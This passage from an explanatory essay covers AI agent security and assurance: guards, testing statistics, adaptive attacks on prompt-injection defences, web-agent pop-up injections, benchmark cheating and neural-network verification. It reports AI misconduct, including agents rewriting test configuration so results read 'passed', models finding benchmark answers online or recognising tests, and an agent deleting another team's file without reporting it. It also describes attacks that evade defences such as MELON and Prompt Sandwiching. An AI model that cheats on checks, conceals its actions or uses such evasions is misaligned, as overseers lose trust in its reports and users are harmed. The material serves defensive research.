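FIDES can adapt its plan to what it finds, which suits tasks that nobody can plan in advance. CaMeL fixes its program before any outside text arrives, which makes its sequence of actions easier to inspect. Costa and colleagues prove that FIDES controls the direct copying of secrets, but not what an observer might infer from the agent's choice of actions. Garby and colleagues point out that CaMeL has no comparable proof, and they propose a programming language for agents that has one. An agent they built in this language resisted attacks in all but two of 1,296 attacked runs on the banking tasks.

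### Guards and the safe use of AI

Engineers who build aircraft and nuclear plants reached a similar position by thinking about accidents instead of attackers. *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) distinguishes "safe AI", in which engineers try to make the model itself trustworthy, from "safe use of AI", in which they build a system that stays safe when the model is wrong. It recommends aiming for safe use, and credits the distinction to Winther and Fredriksen.

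The main tool is a guard, a simpler and independent component that checks the learned part while it runs and steps in when necessary. The clearest example in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) is a drone that is safe as long as it stays inside a certain block of airspace. A learned system can fly it in any way within that block, while a conventional navigation system monitors the drone's position and takes over if it reaches the edge. Engineers can assure this guard by established methods because it contains no machine learning.

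A self-driving car is harder to guard because the guard must locate pedestrians to check whether a manoeuvre is safe, and that may itself require machine learning. If the guard and the driving system both miss the same pedestrian, the guard gives no protection. Multiplying their failure rates would understate this risk. Two independent systems that each fail once in 10,000 cases would fail together once in 100 million, but difficult cases tend to cause both to fail.

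Bloomfield and Rushby therefore recommend several layers, as in a nuclear power station. An operating system runs the plant, a limitation system corrects it if it strays from normal conditions, and a highly assured shutdown system is the last resort. The limitation system makes expensive shutdowns rarer, even if its exact reliability is unknown.

The company could arrange its email agent in the same way. A second model could review each draft, and an ordinary program could compare any refund with the amount approved in the order system. If the figures differed, the program would hold the message for an employee. It would catch an unapproved refund that it recognised, whether an attacker or a misunderstanding had caused it.

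### Harm that the rules miss

All these designs still assume that someone can write the policy down precisely, but people give agents instructions in ordinary language. An instruction like "do not share sensitive data" doesn't define "sensitive". Christodorescu and colleagues would like software to translate such instructions into formal rules and verify that both versions allow the same actions in every situation. Ordinary language is too ambiguous for this check to be exact. If a language model does the translation, its mistakes become part of the trusted policy that the monitor enforces.

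The policy also has to match the actions that the monitor can observe. A rule about sending email is easy to apply to a tool called "send email". But agents that operate a computer through its screen produce clicks at particular coordinates, and the same click might log in or delete a file, depending on what is on the screen. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* describes a system called ceLLMate, which addresses this problem for browser agents by applying its rules to the messages that the browser exchanges with websites. Those messages show what a click did, but many desktop programs have no equivalent.

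*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapted CaMeL to computer-use agents. The planning model had to prepare for many possible screens, so its plans averaged about 41 tool calls, compared with five on AgentDojo. The system kept up to 57 per cent of the performance of leading models on a standard test of computer use. Misleading content on the screen could still push the agent down the wrong branch of its plan, and Foerster and colleagues expect any defence against this to be probabilistic.

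Harm can also occur entirely within the agent's permissions. Text in a stranger's email might make a summary empty or wrong. Costa and colleagues found cases, which their policies did not prevent, where an injection changed the agent's text without changing its actions or revealing a secret. The email agent can also give a customer bad advice when every label and permission is correct, it uses only public documents, and the recipient is approved.

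### The case for making models more robust

These gaps are the best argument for continuing to improve the model itself. A company can forbid sending contracts outside the company, but it can't write a rule that identifies every misleading answer. Where no rule can express the harm, safety depends on the model's judgement, perhaps with a person or another model checking it. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that it isn't easy to specify or check for a correct result in general office work. Their advice to stop trying to align models is therefore hard to accept, at least for agents that write to customers.

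Christodorescu and colleagues accept that better models reduce successful attacks, and that system-level controls cost money, slow the system and prevent some tasks from being completed. But they object to relying on the model alone. An instruction may be ambiguous, and a model that usually behaves well may still take a forbidden action when an attacker changes the input. For harms that a company can define, such as a payment to an unapproved account, an independent check is better because it doesn't depend on how the model interprets the request.

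The AgentDojo results partly support both sides. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without CaMeL, so adding CaMeL there reduced the number of tasks completed without stopping any additional attacks. However, the benchmark's attacks were fixed in advance, and Peters-Gill and colleagues note that in a large public competition, attackers who adapted their methods had some success against every leading model tested.

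## What testing can show about behaviour

GPT-5.5's clean record on AgentDojo is evidence about its behaviour, but the strength of that evidence depends on how many trials the testers ran and how they chose them. The number of trials limits what anyone can claim even when nobody is attacking the system.

### The rule of three

Suppose the email agent sends a harmful reply to a fraction p of ordinary emails, and a tester gives it n emails picked at random from those that customers write. If the trials are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't change the chances in another, the agent handles all n correctly with probability

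(1 − p)ⁿ

After a clean test, the tester wants to rule out high values of p. The usual convention is to rule out any value that would produce a clean test less than 5 per cent of the time. The borderline value satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n · ln(1 − p) = −2.996. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

Under the rule of three, a tester who sees no failures in n trials can claim with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below 3/n, so 300 trials without a failure support a claim of less than 1 per cent. Showing that the rate is below one in a million takes about 3 million trials without a failure, or more than eight years for an agent that receives a thousand emails a day. A single failure raises the requirement to about 4.7 million trials. A stricter convention, which allows for errors in both directions, replaces the 3 with 3.7 and gives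 the bound of about 0.4 per cent for multi-CaMeL's 949 tasks without a failure.

The rule applies only to fresh trials. If the tester finds failures, retrains the agent and runs the same emails again, the agent may pass only because it has learned those emails.

### Repeated attempts

An attacker benefits from the same arithmetic. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, at least one of k independent attempts succeeds with probability

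1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If each attempt has a 1 per cent chance of success, an attacker has a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts and a 99 per cent chance in 500. Three hundred clean trials therefore don't rule out a success rate at which an attacker would probably get through by sending 100 emails. To show that the attacker's chance of succeeding at least once in k attempts is below r, the tester needs about 3k/r clean trials, because the success rate per attempt has to be below about r/k. Showing that the chance is below 1 per cent over 100 attempts would take about 30,000 clean trials.

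Both formulas assume independence, an assumption that often fails for agents. Suppose 1 per cent of attack emails always work and the rest never do. An attacker who sends one randomly chosen email 100 times has a 1 per cent chance of success, while one who sends 100 different randomly chosen emails has a 63 per cent chance. An attacker who learns from each refusal can do even better.

Testers face the same problem when they repeat their inputs. Ten emails run 30 times each produce 300 results, but those results may contain little more information than ten trials. Statisticians allow for this with an effective sample size:

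effective n = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here m is the number of runs per email and ρ is the correlation between runs of the same email. If ρ is 0.5, the 300 runs provide as much information as about 19 independent runs, and the bound rises from 1 per cent to about 15 per cent.

The success rate per message is a poor guide to what a skilled attacker can do, because real attempts can be far from independent. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by an AI security firm, describes a public contest in November 2026 in which 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages to 26 models and 2.8 per cent of the messages succeeded. If every message had the same independent chance of success, a person who sent 100 would have had a 94 per cent chance of at least one success. Only 1,179 participants had any, although the average participant sent more than 1,200 messages. Some people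 presumably gave up after a few messages, but differences in skill and in the models' resistance probably matter too.

### Extreme reliability

Engineers knew about the limits of testing long before language models existed. Designers of aircraft controls commonly aim for no more than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. By the rule of three, a test would need 3 billion failure-free hours to support the claim that software meets this target. That would take about 340,000 years with one copy of the software, and still 34 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

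Butler and Finelli examined ways around this problem in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). One is to extrapolate from how the failure rate falls as programmers fix faults, but at such low rates this also takes far too much testing. Another is to have separate teams write versions of a program and combine the outputs by voting. The versions may fail on the same difficult cases, as may a guard and the system it monitors, and showing that the versions fail independently would take as much testing as showing the original claim.

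Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), using Bayesian statistics, which combine prior beliefs with new evidence. Suppose a system has run for t₀ hours without failing, and the assessor began by treating every failure rate as equally plausible. The chance that it runs for another t hours without failing is then

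t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After a thousand hours of testing without a failure, the chance of another thousand without one is only one half. Assessors can claim more if they already have good reasons to expect high reliability, such as experience with similar systems, but a claim of one failure in a billion hours would have to rest almost entirely on those reasons rather than on the tests. Proofs that cover every input don't depend on counting failure-free hours, though they have other limits.

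### Waymo's 270 million miles

Waymo's driverless cars have an unusually long record. In November 2026, Fortune reported that the company had analysed more than 270 million driverless miles through June and found 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had.

Deaths are much harder to assess because they are much rarer. Even if nobody had died in a crash during those miles, the rule of three would put the upper limit on the death rate at about 1.1 per 100 million miles (3 divided by 270 million). The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration put the average for all American driving at about 1.2 in 2024, so a perfect record would barely show that the cars were safer than average. With a single death, the upper limit would rise to about 1.8, and the record could no longer rule out a rate above the average. Showing that the cars cause at most half as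 many deaths as the average would take about 500 million miles without a death.

The injury figure is more reliable because injury crashes are common enough to count. The uncertainty in a count of k crashes is roughly √k, so a hundred crashes give a rate accurate to about 10 per cent, and a larger count gives a more accurate rate. Fewer injuries probably mean fewer deaths, but deaths could fall by a different proportion than injuries if the system has trouble with a rare and especially dangerous situation.

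The national death rate includes rural roads, old cars and drunk drivers, while Waymo drives mostly in cities, so the fairest human benchmark for deaths may be lower than 1.2. Waymo also drove those miles with several versions of its software. Each update or recall changes the system, so the earlier versions' record is only indirect evidence about the new one.

### Why random trials do not measure an adversary

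Other road users rarely try to make a Waymo crash. The company's email agent does have to deal with people who want it to fail, and a test on random emails measures the wrong quantity for them. If D(x) is the probability that an ordinary customer writes email x, and f(x) is the chance that the agent fails on it, the random test estimates the average

p = Σ D(x) · f(x)

An attacker chooses which emails to send, so security depends on the largest value of f(x) among the emails the attacker can find and send, rather than on the average over D. If a particular sentence makes the agent disclose a contract every time, but customers write it once in ten million emails, the average is tiny and a random test will almost certainly miss the sentence, yet an attacker who discovers it will succeed with every email.

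An attack can also fail because it is badly designed. In the talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Nicholas Carlini described a defence for an image classifier, published at a leading security conference. The classifier was right on 92 per cent of ordinary images, but when its designers attacked it, its accuracy on a sample of images rose to 100 per cent. Such an increase suggests that the attack is faulty. With a one-character edit, Carlini reversed the direction in which the attack changed the images, and accuracy fell to 5 per cent.

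Carlini argued in a talk that adversarial testing is useful even for people who worry only about accidents. If someone trying to cause a failure can't, chance is unlikely to cause one either. This holds only when the adversary is skilled and searches the inputs that matter. Testers who spend a month on prompt injections, for example, may never try an invoice in Finnish. In the same talk, Carlini said it took about two days to find out whether a defence for image classifiers worked, and doubted that anyone knew how to find this out for language models.

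### Twelve defences against adaptive attackers

The most thorough demonstration of the problem so far is *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025), a paper by researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other organisations. It tested 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. The designers of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero, usually after trying a fixed list of known attacks or a general-purpose attack program that took no account of the defence.

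Adaptive attackers know the defence and change their methods to beat it. Their attacks share a simple loop: propose a text, score the system's response, keep the most promising texts and use them to write new ones. The study used four versions of it:

- Gradient attacks use the model's parameters to calculate which tokens to change.
- Reinforcement learning trains a language model to write attacks by rewarding it for those that score well.
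- Search keeps a varied pool of attacks and has a language model rewrite the best ones.
- Human red teaming relies on people, in this case more than 500 entrants in an online contest with $20,000 in prizes.

The researchers chose the attacks they thought most likely to work on each defence. The rates below are shares of each benchmark's test cases. Because the benchmarks differ, the rates can't be used to rank the defences.

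| Defence | How it works | Result of the automated attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Spotlighting | Marks trusted text and tells the model to attend to it | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Above 95% |
| RPO | Adds a safety prompt optimised against known attacks | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model on jailbreaks | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model on prompt injections | Succeeded in every case tested |
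| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on prompt injections | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | A separate model flags suspicious text | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | A separate model flags suspicious text | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the text disrupts a secret task | Bypassed in every case |
| MELON | Looks for tool calls that occur even without the user's request | 95% |

AgentDojo's fixed attacks had success rates as low as 1 per cent against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching. One attack that beat Prompt Sandwiching presented the attacker's steps as a credential check that the agent had to complete before it could do the user's task. Repeating the user's request did not stop this attack, because the model was still working on that request and treated the check as part of it. Participants in the contest produced another 265 successful attacks against Spotlighting and 178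 against Prompt Sandwiching.

Attacks on MELON, a defence against malicious instructions in the material an agent reads, succeeded more often when the attack program had a description of the defence. MELON runs the agent a second time, replacing the user's request with an instruction to summarise the material. If the same tool calls appear in both runs, they must have come from the material, and MELON raises an alarm. An automated search without a description of MELON reached a success rate of 76 per cent. With the description, the program wrote texts that told the model to ignore the malicious instructions when summarising, and the success rate rose to 95 per cent.

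Nasr and colleagues draw four conclusions. Small fixed tests can mislead, and a defence often turns out to be especially weak when the main evidence for it is that it stopped nearly every attack in a public benchmark. Automated attacks are useful but miss some weaknesses. People are still better attackers. On a selected subset of the tests, the automated search succeeded in 69 per cent of cases, while human contestants collectively succeeded in all of them. Models that grade the results can make mistakes and are themselves open to attack. A test can therefore never prove a defence robust, and the best evidence it can provide is that determined attackers tried to break the defence and failed.

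The comparison between people and programs needs care, because hundreds of contestants had many chances and only one had to succeed. The researchers also deliberately ignored the resources the attacks required. A defence that failed against a long search may still stop a casual attacker, and for this reason they accept that detectors have some practical value. The results show that a low success rate for fixed attacks was almost worthless as evidence about adaptive ones. They don't show that designs like CaMeL fail, because CaMeL fixes the agent's plan before the agent reads outside text, and none of the 12 defences tested does this.

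### Web agents in 2026

Web-browsing agents face attacks through what a page displays. Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, built pages with harmless-looking pop-ups, such as a notice that the user's session has expired. Each pop-up's button leads to a malicious sign-in page, permission request or download, but the screenshot doesn't show the address. An attack counts as a success if the agent completes the attacker's final step, such as typing into the false sign-in page, before the defence raises an alarm.

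The researchers combined ten websites, six pop-ups and three kinds of harm into 180 pages and ran each page three times, for 540 runs per defence. In the adaptive version, a language model was given a description of the defence and rewrote the pop-up for up to ten rounds, using the defence's responses as feedback. The researchers then tested the chosen page in three new runs, so that lucky results during the search didn't count towards the success rate. The attacks succeeded in about 92 per cent of runs on average, both against agents that see only screenshots and those that also get a list of the page's buttons and links.

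That average overstates how much adaptation mattered. With no defence, the original pop-ups succeeded in 89 to 92 per cent of runs, and most defences didn't reduce this. Adaptation mattered for the few defences that seemed to work. Against SnapGuard, which examines screenshots, it raised the success rate on agents with the list of page elements from 15.9 to 80.6 per cent. SnapGuard's good first result was partly an accident, because nearly all its alarms came from a check on image complexity, which plain borders around the screenshots were setting off. Most of the protection disappeared once the attacker changed the look of the page.

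The agents ran on Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model, and larger models may resist better. But the pages also worked, without further changes, on two other models of 12 and 30 billion parameters, in 84 to 95 per cent of runs on average. Repeated runs and shared pop-up designs make the 540 runs less informative than 540 unrelated attacks would be, although this matters little when the rates are this high.

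A defence can also get a good score by stopping everything, so an attack success rate is easy to misread without a false-alarm rate. DeAction, which checks whether each action fits the user's task, raised false alarms in 43 of 60 harmless runs for one type of agent. Zhang, Zhong and colleagues then trained another detector on their own attack pages. The attack success rate fell to zero, but false alarms on legitimate pop-ups rose from 1.1 to 76.7 per cent for the same type of agent.

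### Benchmarks that reward cheating

Every test also needs a reliable way to tell success from failure. When Nasr and colleagues attacked StruQ, their attack-writing model got a high score by repeating a phrase many times, which revealed nothing useful about the defence. Getting a high score without doing the intended task is called reward hacking. Because of this problem, the researchers checked the successful attacks by hand.

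Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, examined how easily agents can cheat on popular benchmarks. One of them, SWE-bench, gives an agent a real software bug report and runs the project's tests on the agent's repair. The repair may include new files, and the tests run in the same container. An agent can therefore add a configuration file that the testing program loads automatically, with nine lines of code that change the reported results to "passed", and score 100 per cent without fixing any bugs.

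In ordinary security terms, the agent can write to part of the benchmark's trusted computing base. Wang and colleagues sorted such mistakes into eight classes, including answers left where the agent can read them, graders that run the agent's code and model judges that are open to prompt injection. They built BenchJack, a program that has a coding agent map a benchmark, look for these flaws and write an exploit, using only information and actions available to a model during a normal test. It found 219 flaws in ten benchmarks and achieved near-perfect scores on nine of them without solving any tasks.

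Some published scores depend on cheating, though the existence of a cheat doesn't show that any particular score does. Wang and colleagues cite a coding model, IQuest-Coder-V1, whose developers claimed a score of 81.4 per cent on SWE-bench. About a quarter of its correct answers were copied from repairs in the project's history. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) audited 22 models on 23 hacking tasks. Under the ordinary instructions, the models passed 41.5 per cent of the tasks on average, but only 26.1 per cent without cheating. Some had searched the internet for published solutions. Explicit prohibitions and a threat of automatic failure reduced cheating overall but didn't end it, and four models cheated more under these prompts.

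A model can also undermine a test by recognising it. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) describes how Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes worked out which benchmark it was taking, then found and decoded the answers online. A model that recognises a test may behave differently during it than in deployment.

BenchJack can also propose fixes to a benchmark and then attack the repaired version. On four benchmarks without fundamental design flaws, this reduced the share of tasks open to cheating from nearly all to under 10 per cent. On two of them, BenchJack could no longer find any such tasks, though a stronger attacker might. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants shortcuts in coding tasks so that a program can detect their use. This avoids relying on human or model judges, who may miss cheating, but the measured rate of cheating depends on how tempting the planted shortcuts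 are.

### The case for measuring process

The Berryville Institute of Machine Learning, a research group co-founded by the software-security specialist Gary McGraw, argues in *No Security Meter for AI* (2026) that no existing instrument can measure how secure an AI system is, and that a high benchmark score is no substitute for such a measurement. The report cites a Berkeley finding that an agent can get near-perfect scores on eight prominent benchmarks without completing a task.

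Part of BIML's argument is that a benchmark can measure whether a model answers questions about security correctly, but a model that answers them well may still be insecure. BIML also argues that security is a property of the whole system. The same model might be safe in an agent that can only read public documents and dangerous in one that can read contracts and send email, so no score for the model alone can show whether a system is secure.

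BIML compares AI security in 2026 with software security in 1998, when specialists concentrated on penetration tests and one kind of memory error. Over the following decades, they learned to analyse source code and designs, and eventually to measure how organisations develop software. The main example of such measurement is *Building Security in Maturity Model (BSIMM) Version 9*, which McGraw, Migues and West built from observations of 120 firms. A company uses it to compare its security activities with those of the other firms and decide which to add.

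For AI, BIML recommends good assurance processes and cleaning up "WHAT piles". In Dark Reading's *Researchers Map AI Threat Landscape Risks*, McGraw explained that a WHAT pile is a huge collection of examples of what developers want, which they use to train a machine when they can't write down how to do a task. Since nobody fully understands the trained machine, it helps to know where the pile came from. This is a sound argument for process evidence, because a backdoor with an unknown trigger will almost never show up in a behavioural test, but records of who supplied the data and who could change it may reveal an opportunity to plant one.

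Process measures have a serious weakness, however. BSIMM records what firms do, but common activities aren't necessarily effective. On his *BSIMM* page, McGraw describes it as a reflection of software security, not a how-to guide. A company could follow every common practice and still deploy an email agent that follows instructions from strangers, much as a product can earn a high Common Criteria grade and still need patches.

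Comparison with other firms is also less useful while they are still learning. Synopsys reported that most participants in BSIMM's fifteenth edition had yet to define the new attack surface (the points where an attacker can try to get in) that AI creates. At that stage, a company with an average score would learn mainly that it was as unprepared as its peers. BIML may be more hopeful about this approach because McGraw also helped create BSIMM.

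A successful attack in a fair test proves that a weakness exists, and repeating the test after a change can show that things have got worse. BIML therefore goes too far when it says that benchmarks don't work. But a pass means little unless the testers tried hard to find weaknesses, and process evidence is most useful for judging whether they did.

### Gray Swan's cheating rates

The reward-hacking results in Gray Swan's tracker, launched in December 2026, are a good example of what a carefully measured rate can support. Each figure is the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Gray Swan keeps the scenarios private so that developers can't train on them. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one scenario in which an agent had to free up space in a shared file store. The agent deleted a large file that another team was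 still using and didn't report it.

The scenarios cover 11 simulated environments, and Gray Swan ran each variant of a scenario five times. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, at 0.8 per cent. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 each scored 4.1 per cent, Google's Gemini 4 Neon 8.0 per cent and Gemini 3.8 Flash 62.8 per cent.

The gap between Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash is far too large to be chance. The order at the top is much less certain. Faisal gives a confidence interval of 1.2 to 7.8 per cent for Opus 5.5. If this is the usual 95 per cent interval, the standard error for Opus is about 1.7 percentage points. The gap of 3.3 points between Opus and Astra is then only about twice that standard error, even before allowing for the uncertainty in Astra's figure. Because every model was tested on the same scenarios, comparing them scenario by scenario could give a clearer answer.

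The average also doesn't show where the cheating occurs. One model could score 8.0 per cent by cheating in every run of two scenarios and never in the other 23, and another by cheating in 8 per cent of the runs of every scenario. A company could avoid the first model's cheating by not using it for those two kinds of task, but would have to monitor the second on every task. Gray Swan publishes results for each environment, and these are more useful to a buyer than the ranking.

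None of these figures predicts how often the email agent would cheat in its own job. Predicting that would require test scenarios that resemble the company's work, in roughly the proportions in which they occur. Repeating the same 25 scenarios more times would measure behaviour in them more precisely, but would not show what happens in other scenarios.

Small changes in wording can matter more than sampling error. Hoang (2026), in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, told an Astra model that it was being tested on "your ability" to play chess and left a chess program available. The model used the program in all 20 runs. When Hoang added a definition stating that the ability had to come from the model's own thinking, the model didn't use the program in any of five runs. Five runs are too few to rule out a rate as high as 45 per cent, but the drop from 20 out of 20 is far larger than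 chance would explain. Whether the model cheated in the first 20 runs depends on whether a reasonable reader would have understood that rule from the original wording.

According to Faisal, Gray Swan funds its public tests itself and has written rules on conflicts of interest, but AI developers also pay it for private tests. Buyers should know this, as they should about any auditor whose customers include the firms it rates.

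### What a sound test report states

A test report should let a reader work out which claims the results support. For the email agent, it might contain the following entries (the figures are invented).

| Entry | Example |
| --- | --- |
| System | The exact model version, instructions, tools and permissions |
| Claim | The agent does not send confidential information outside the company |
| Ordinary inputs | 3,000 different emails, drawn at random from last quarter's mail and not used in training |
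| Definition of failure | Any confidential fact in an outgoing reply |
| Judging | Two employees read every reply separately, and a third settled disagreements |
| Ordinary result | No failures, so the rate for similar mail is below 0.1% with 95% confidence |
| Attackers | Five specialists with two weeks, full knowledge of the defences and access to the agent's replies |
| Attack result | 4,000 attempts; one specialist obtained a contract on attempt 1,900 and could then repeat the attack in 18 of 20 new runs |
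| False alarms | The defences blocked 60 of the 3,000 ordinary emails |
| Expiry | The results lapse when the model, instructions, tools or permissions change |

The ordinary and adversarial results need separate entries. Combining them would give one failure in 7,000 trials and hide an attack that works nine times out of ten. The attack entry also gives the number of attempts and the success rate once the attacker had found the method, because the next attacker may already know it.

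If the specialists had failed, the report could state that five people with full knowledge of the defences did not break them in two weeks. Their 4,000 failed attempts would not justify a claim that fewer than 0.075 per cent of attacks would succeed, because the attempts were neither random nor independent. The report should also disclose any earlier rounds of testing. A company that tests ten versions of its agent and publishes only the best result has partly selected for luck, so it needs to test the chosen version on new emails to find out how good it is.

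## Mathematical proofs about learned systems

Unlike a test, a proof can cover every input in a stated range. Researchers prove properties of trained models in two main ways. Exact verification turns the model's arithmetic into constraints and searches for an input that breaks a rule. Randomized smoothing runs the model on many noisy copies of an input and derives a guarantee from the answers. Both methods need a precise statement of what to prove, which researchers usually lack for language models.

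### A network as a set of constraints

Most of a neural network's arithmetic consists of weighted sums, like the simple spam filter's score. Between the sums, many networks apply a function called ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero:

ReLU(x) = max(0, x)

A verifier is a program that tries to prove a property of a network. It writes a constraint for every sum and every ReLU, then adds the negation of the property. Any input that satisfies all the constraints is a counterexample, and if there is none, the property holds for the whole input range.

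A tiny network might compute y = max(0, x) + max(0, −x), where x lies between −1 and 1. To prove that y never exceeds 1, the verifier looks for an x that makes y greater than 1. If x is zero or positive, y equals x, and if x is negative, y equals −x. Both are at most 1, so there is no counterexample, and the property holds for all of the infinitely many values of x in the range.

Each ReLU can be on or off, so a network with n of them has up to 2ⁿ combinations, or about 10⁹⁰ for 300 ReLUs. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) made the search practical for networks of that size. The program first assigns a trial value to every part of the network and allows some of these values to break the ReLU rule. It then repairs them one by one, and splits a ReLU into its two cases only after repairing it five times. It also keeps narrowing the range of each value, since a ReLU whose input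 can't be negative needs no splitting. After the program had split about a tenth of the ReLUs, this narrowing often determined whether each of the others was on or off.

### The ACAS Xu networks

Katz and colleagues tried Reluplex on prototype networks for ACAS Xu, a system that helps unmanned aircraft avoid collisions. Its designers had stored the advice for each situation in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which raised concerns about memory on aircraft hardware. They trained 45 small networks to replace the table, and these take up less than 3 megabytes.

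Each network receives five numbers: the distance and direction to the other aircraft (the intruder), the intruder's heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. It scores five possible advisories: "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to either side. A network has 300 ReLUs and about 13,000 parameters. Engineers had tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but a network could still give bad advice in a situation between the tested ones.

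Katz and colleagues checked ten properties, including these:

| Property | Result |
| --- | --- |
| If the intruder is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a fixed limit (low scores are better) | Proved for 41 networks; time ran out on 4 |
| In similar conditions, "clear of conflict" is never the worst-scoring advisory | Proved for 1 network; false for 35 |
| If the intruder is directly ahead, the network never advises "clear of conflict" (two versions) | Proved for all 42 networks checked |
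| If the intruder is near and approaching from the left, the network advises a strong right turn | Proved for the 1 network checked |
| If the vertical separation is large, the network never advises a strong turn | Time ran out on the 1 network checked |
| If the vertical separation is large and the last advice was "weak left", the network repeats it or advises "clear of conflict" | False for the 1 network checked |

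The proofs of the first property took more than four days of computing in total. The last property failed on an input where the network's output differed from the original table, and the developers planned to retrain the network. The 35 failures of the second property turned out to be acceptable because the networks are strongly biased toward repeating their previous advice. The property itself was wrong, which shows how hard it is to specify good behaviour even for a small system.

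The proofs concern the advice and don't establish that an aircraft following it will avoid a collision. Reluplex also rounds numbers as it calculates, so Katz and colleagues could not fully guarantee its answers.

### The scale reached in 2026

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on the latest annual contest between verifiers. Thirteen verifiers attempted 3,373 questions in the main track. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of them, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Three verifiers settled all 186 questions about ACAS Xu, with a limit of 116 seconds per question.

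The best verifiers work with bounds. If a lies between 1 and 2 and b lies between 0 and 3, then 2a − b lies between −1 and 4. A verifier calculates such ranges through the network, layer by layer. If the final range contains no violation, the property holds. Simple ranges often become too wide to prove anything because they ignore how the values depend on each other. The verifier then divides the problem into smaller cases and calculates tighter bounds for each.

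The largest network in the contest was VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, over 10,000 times as many as an ACAS Xu network. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties of it. Some properties allowed changes to a single pixel and others to all 150,528 colour values, but each covered only small changes to one picture, so the proofs don't extend to other pictures.

A network's size alone is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The contest also included vision transformers, image classifiers built in a similar way to language models. They had only 68,000 to 76,000 parameters, yet α,β-CROWN settled 123 of the 200 questions about them. Another program, ACT, reported proofs for all 200, but most questions with counterexamples had been removed from the set, so it is a poor test of whether a verifier's proofs are sound.

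Developers can train a network to be easier to verify, but it may then make more mistakes. One such network correctly classified 83.5 per cent of unaltered pictures from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images. The verification program α,β-CROWN could prove that the network stayed correct on 66.0 per cent of the pictures under any change of up to two levels out of 255 in each colour value.

Verifiers can be wrong. Eight of the 13 gave at least one answer that was incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample, and the winner gave one. Anyone who relies on such a proof has to include the verifier in the trusted computing base. The organisers hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check, as the checker Rocq can for the 123 software libraries. AI has made verifiers easier to build. A team at Stony Brook University used Claude Code to write Vibecheck in two months, and it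 came second, settling 3,108 questions with no recorded errors.

### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing works on networks of any size because it uses only their predicted classes. It turns an existing classifier f into a new one, g. To classify an image, g adds random noise to many copies of it and chooses the class that f is most likely to give them. Each colour value ranges from 0 (dark) to 1 (full brightness), and the noise changes it by a random amount from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ.

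Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, calculate a guarantee for one image as follows:

1. Make 100 noisy copies, run f on each and note the most common class, A.
2. Make 100,000 new noisy copies and count how many f assigns to A.
3. Use the count to calculate pA, a lower bound on the probability that f gives A under this noise. The method allows a 0.1 per cent chance that the bound is too high.
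4. Set pB = 1 − pA, which is an upper bound on the probability of any other class.
5. If pA is above one half, return A and the radius R. Otherwise return no answer.

The radius is

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard normal distribution that has a fraction p of the distribution below it. For every change to the image smaller than the radius R, g still outputs A. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the image's values.

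The guarantee works because changing the image by a distance d moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by d. The old and new clouds overlap, so the probability of A can't drop suddenly. With pB = 1 − pA, the lowest it can fall is

Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − d/σ)

where Φ(z) is the fraction of the distribution below z. This reaches one half exactly when d equals R.

Suppose σ = 0.5, pA = 0.99 and pB = 0.01. Then

R = 0.25 × (2.326 + 2.326) ≈ 1.16

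A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. If an attacker spreads the change evenly, each value can move by 1.16/√150,528, or about 0.003, which is roughly three-quarters of one grey level out of 255. The same guarantee also covers changing a single colour value from 0 to 255 and leaving the rest unchanged.

The noise is far larger than the evenly spread change, since a σ of 0.5 is about 128 grey levels. The classifier has to recognise objects through the noise, which reduces accuracy. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, Cohen and colleagues' classifier with this σ was right on 57 per cent of images. It was right with a guaranteed radius of at least 1 on 37 per cent of images, and with a guaranteed radius of at least 2 on 19 per cent. Each certificate took 110 seconds to compute on the hardware of the time.

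The number of copies also limits the radius. Even if f assigns all 100,000 copies to the same class, the bound pA is only about 0.99993, by the same reasoning as the rule of three. The radius then can't exceed about 3.8σ, or 1.9 in this example.

### From "certified" to "secure"

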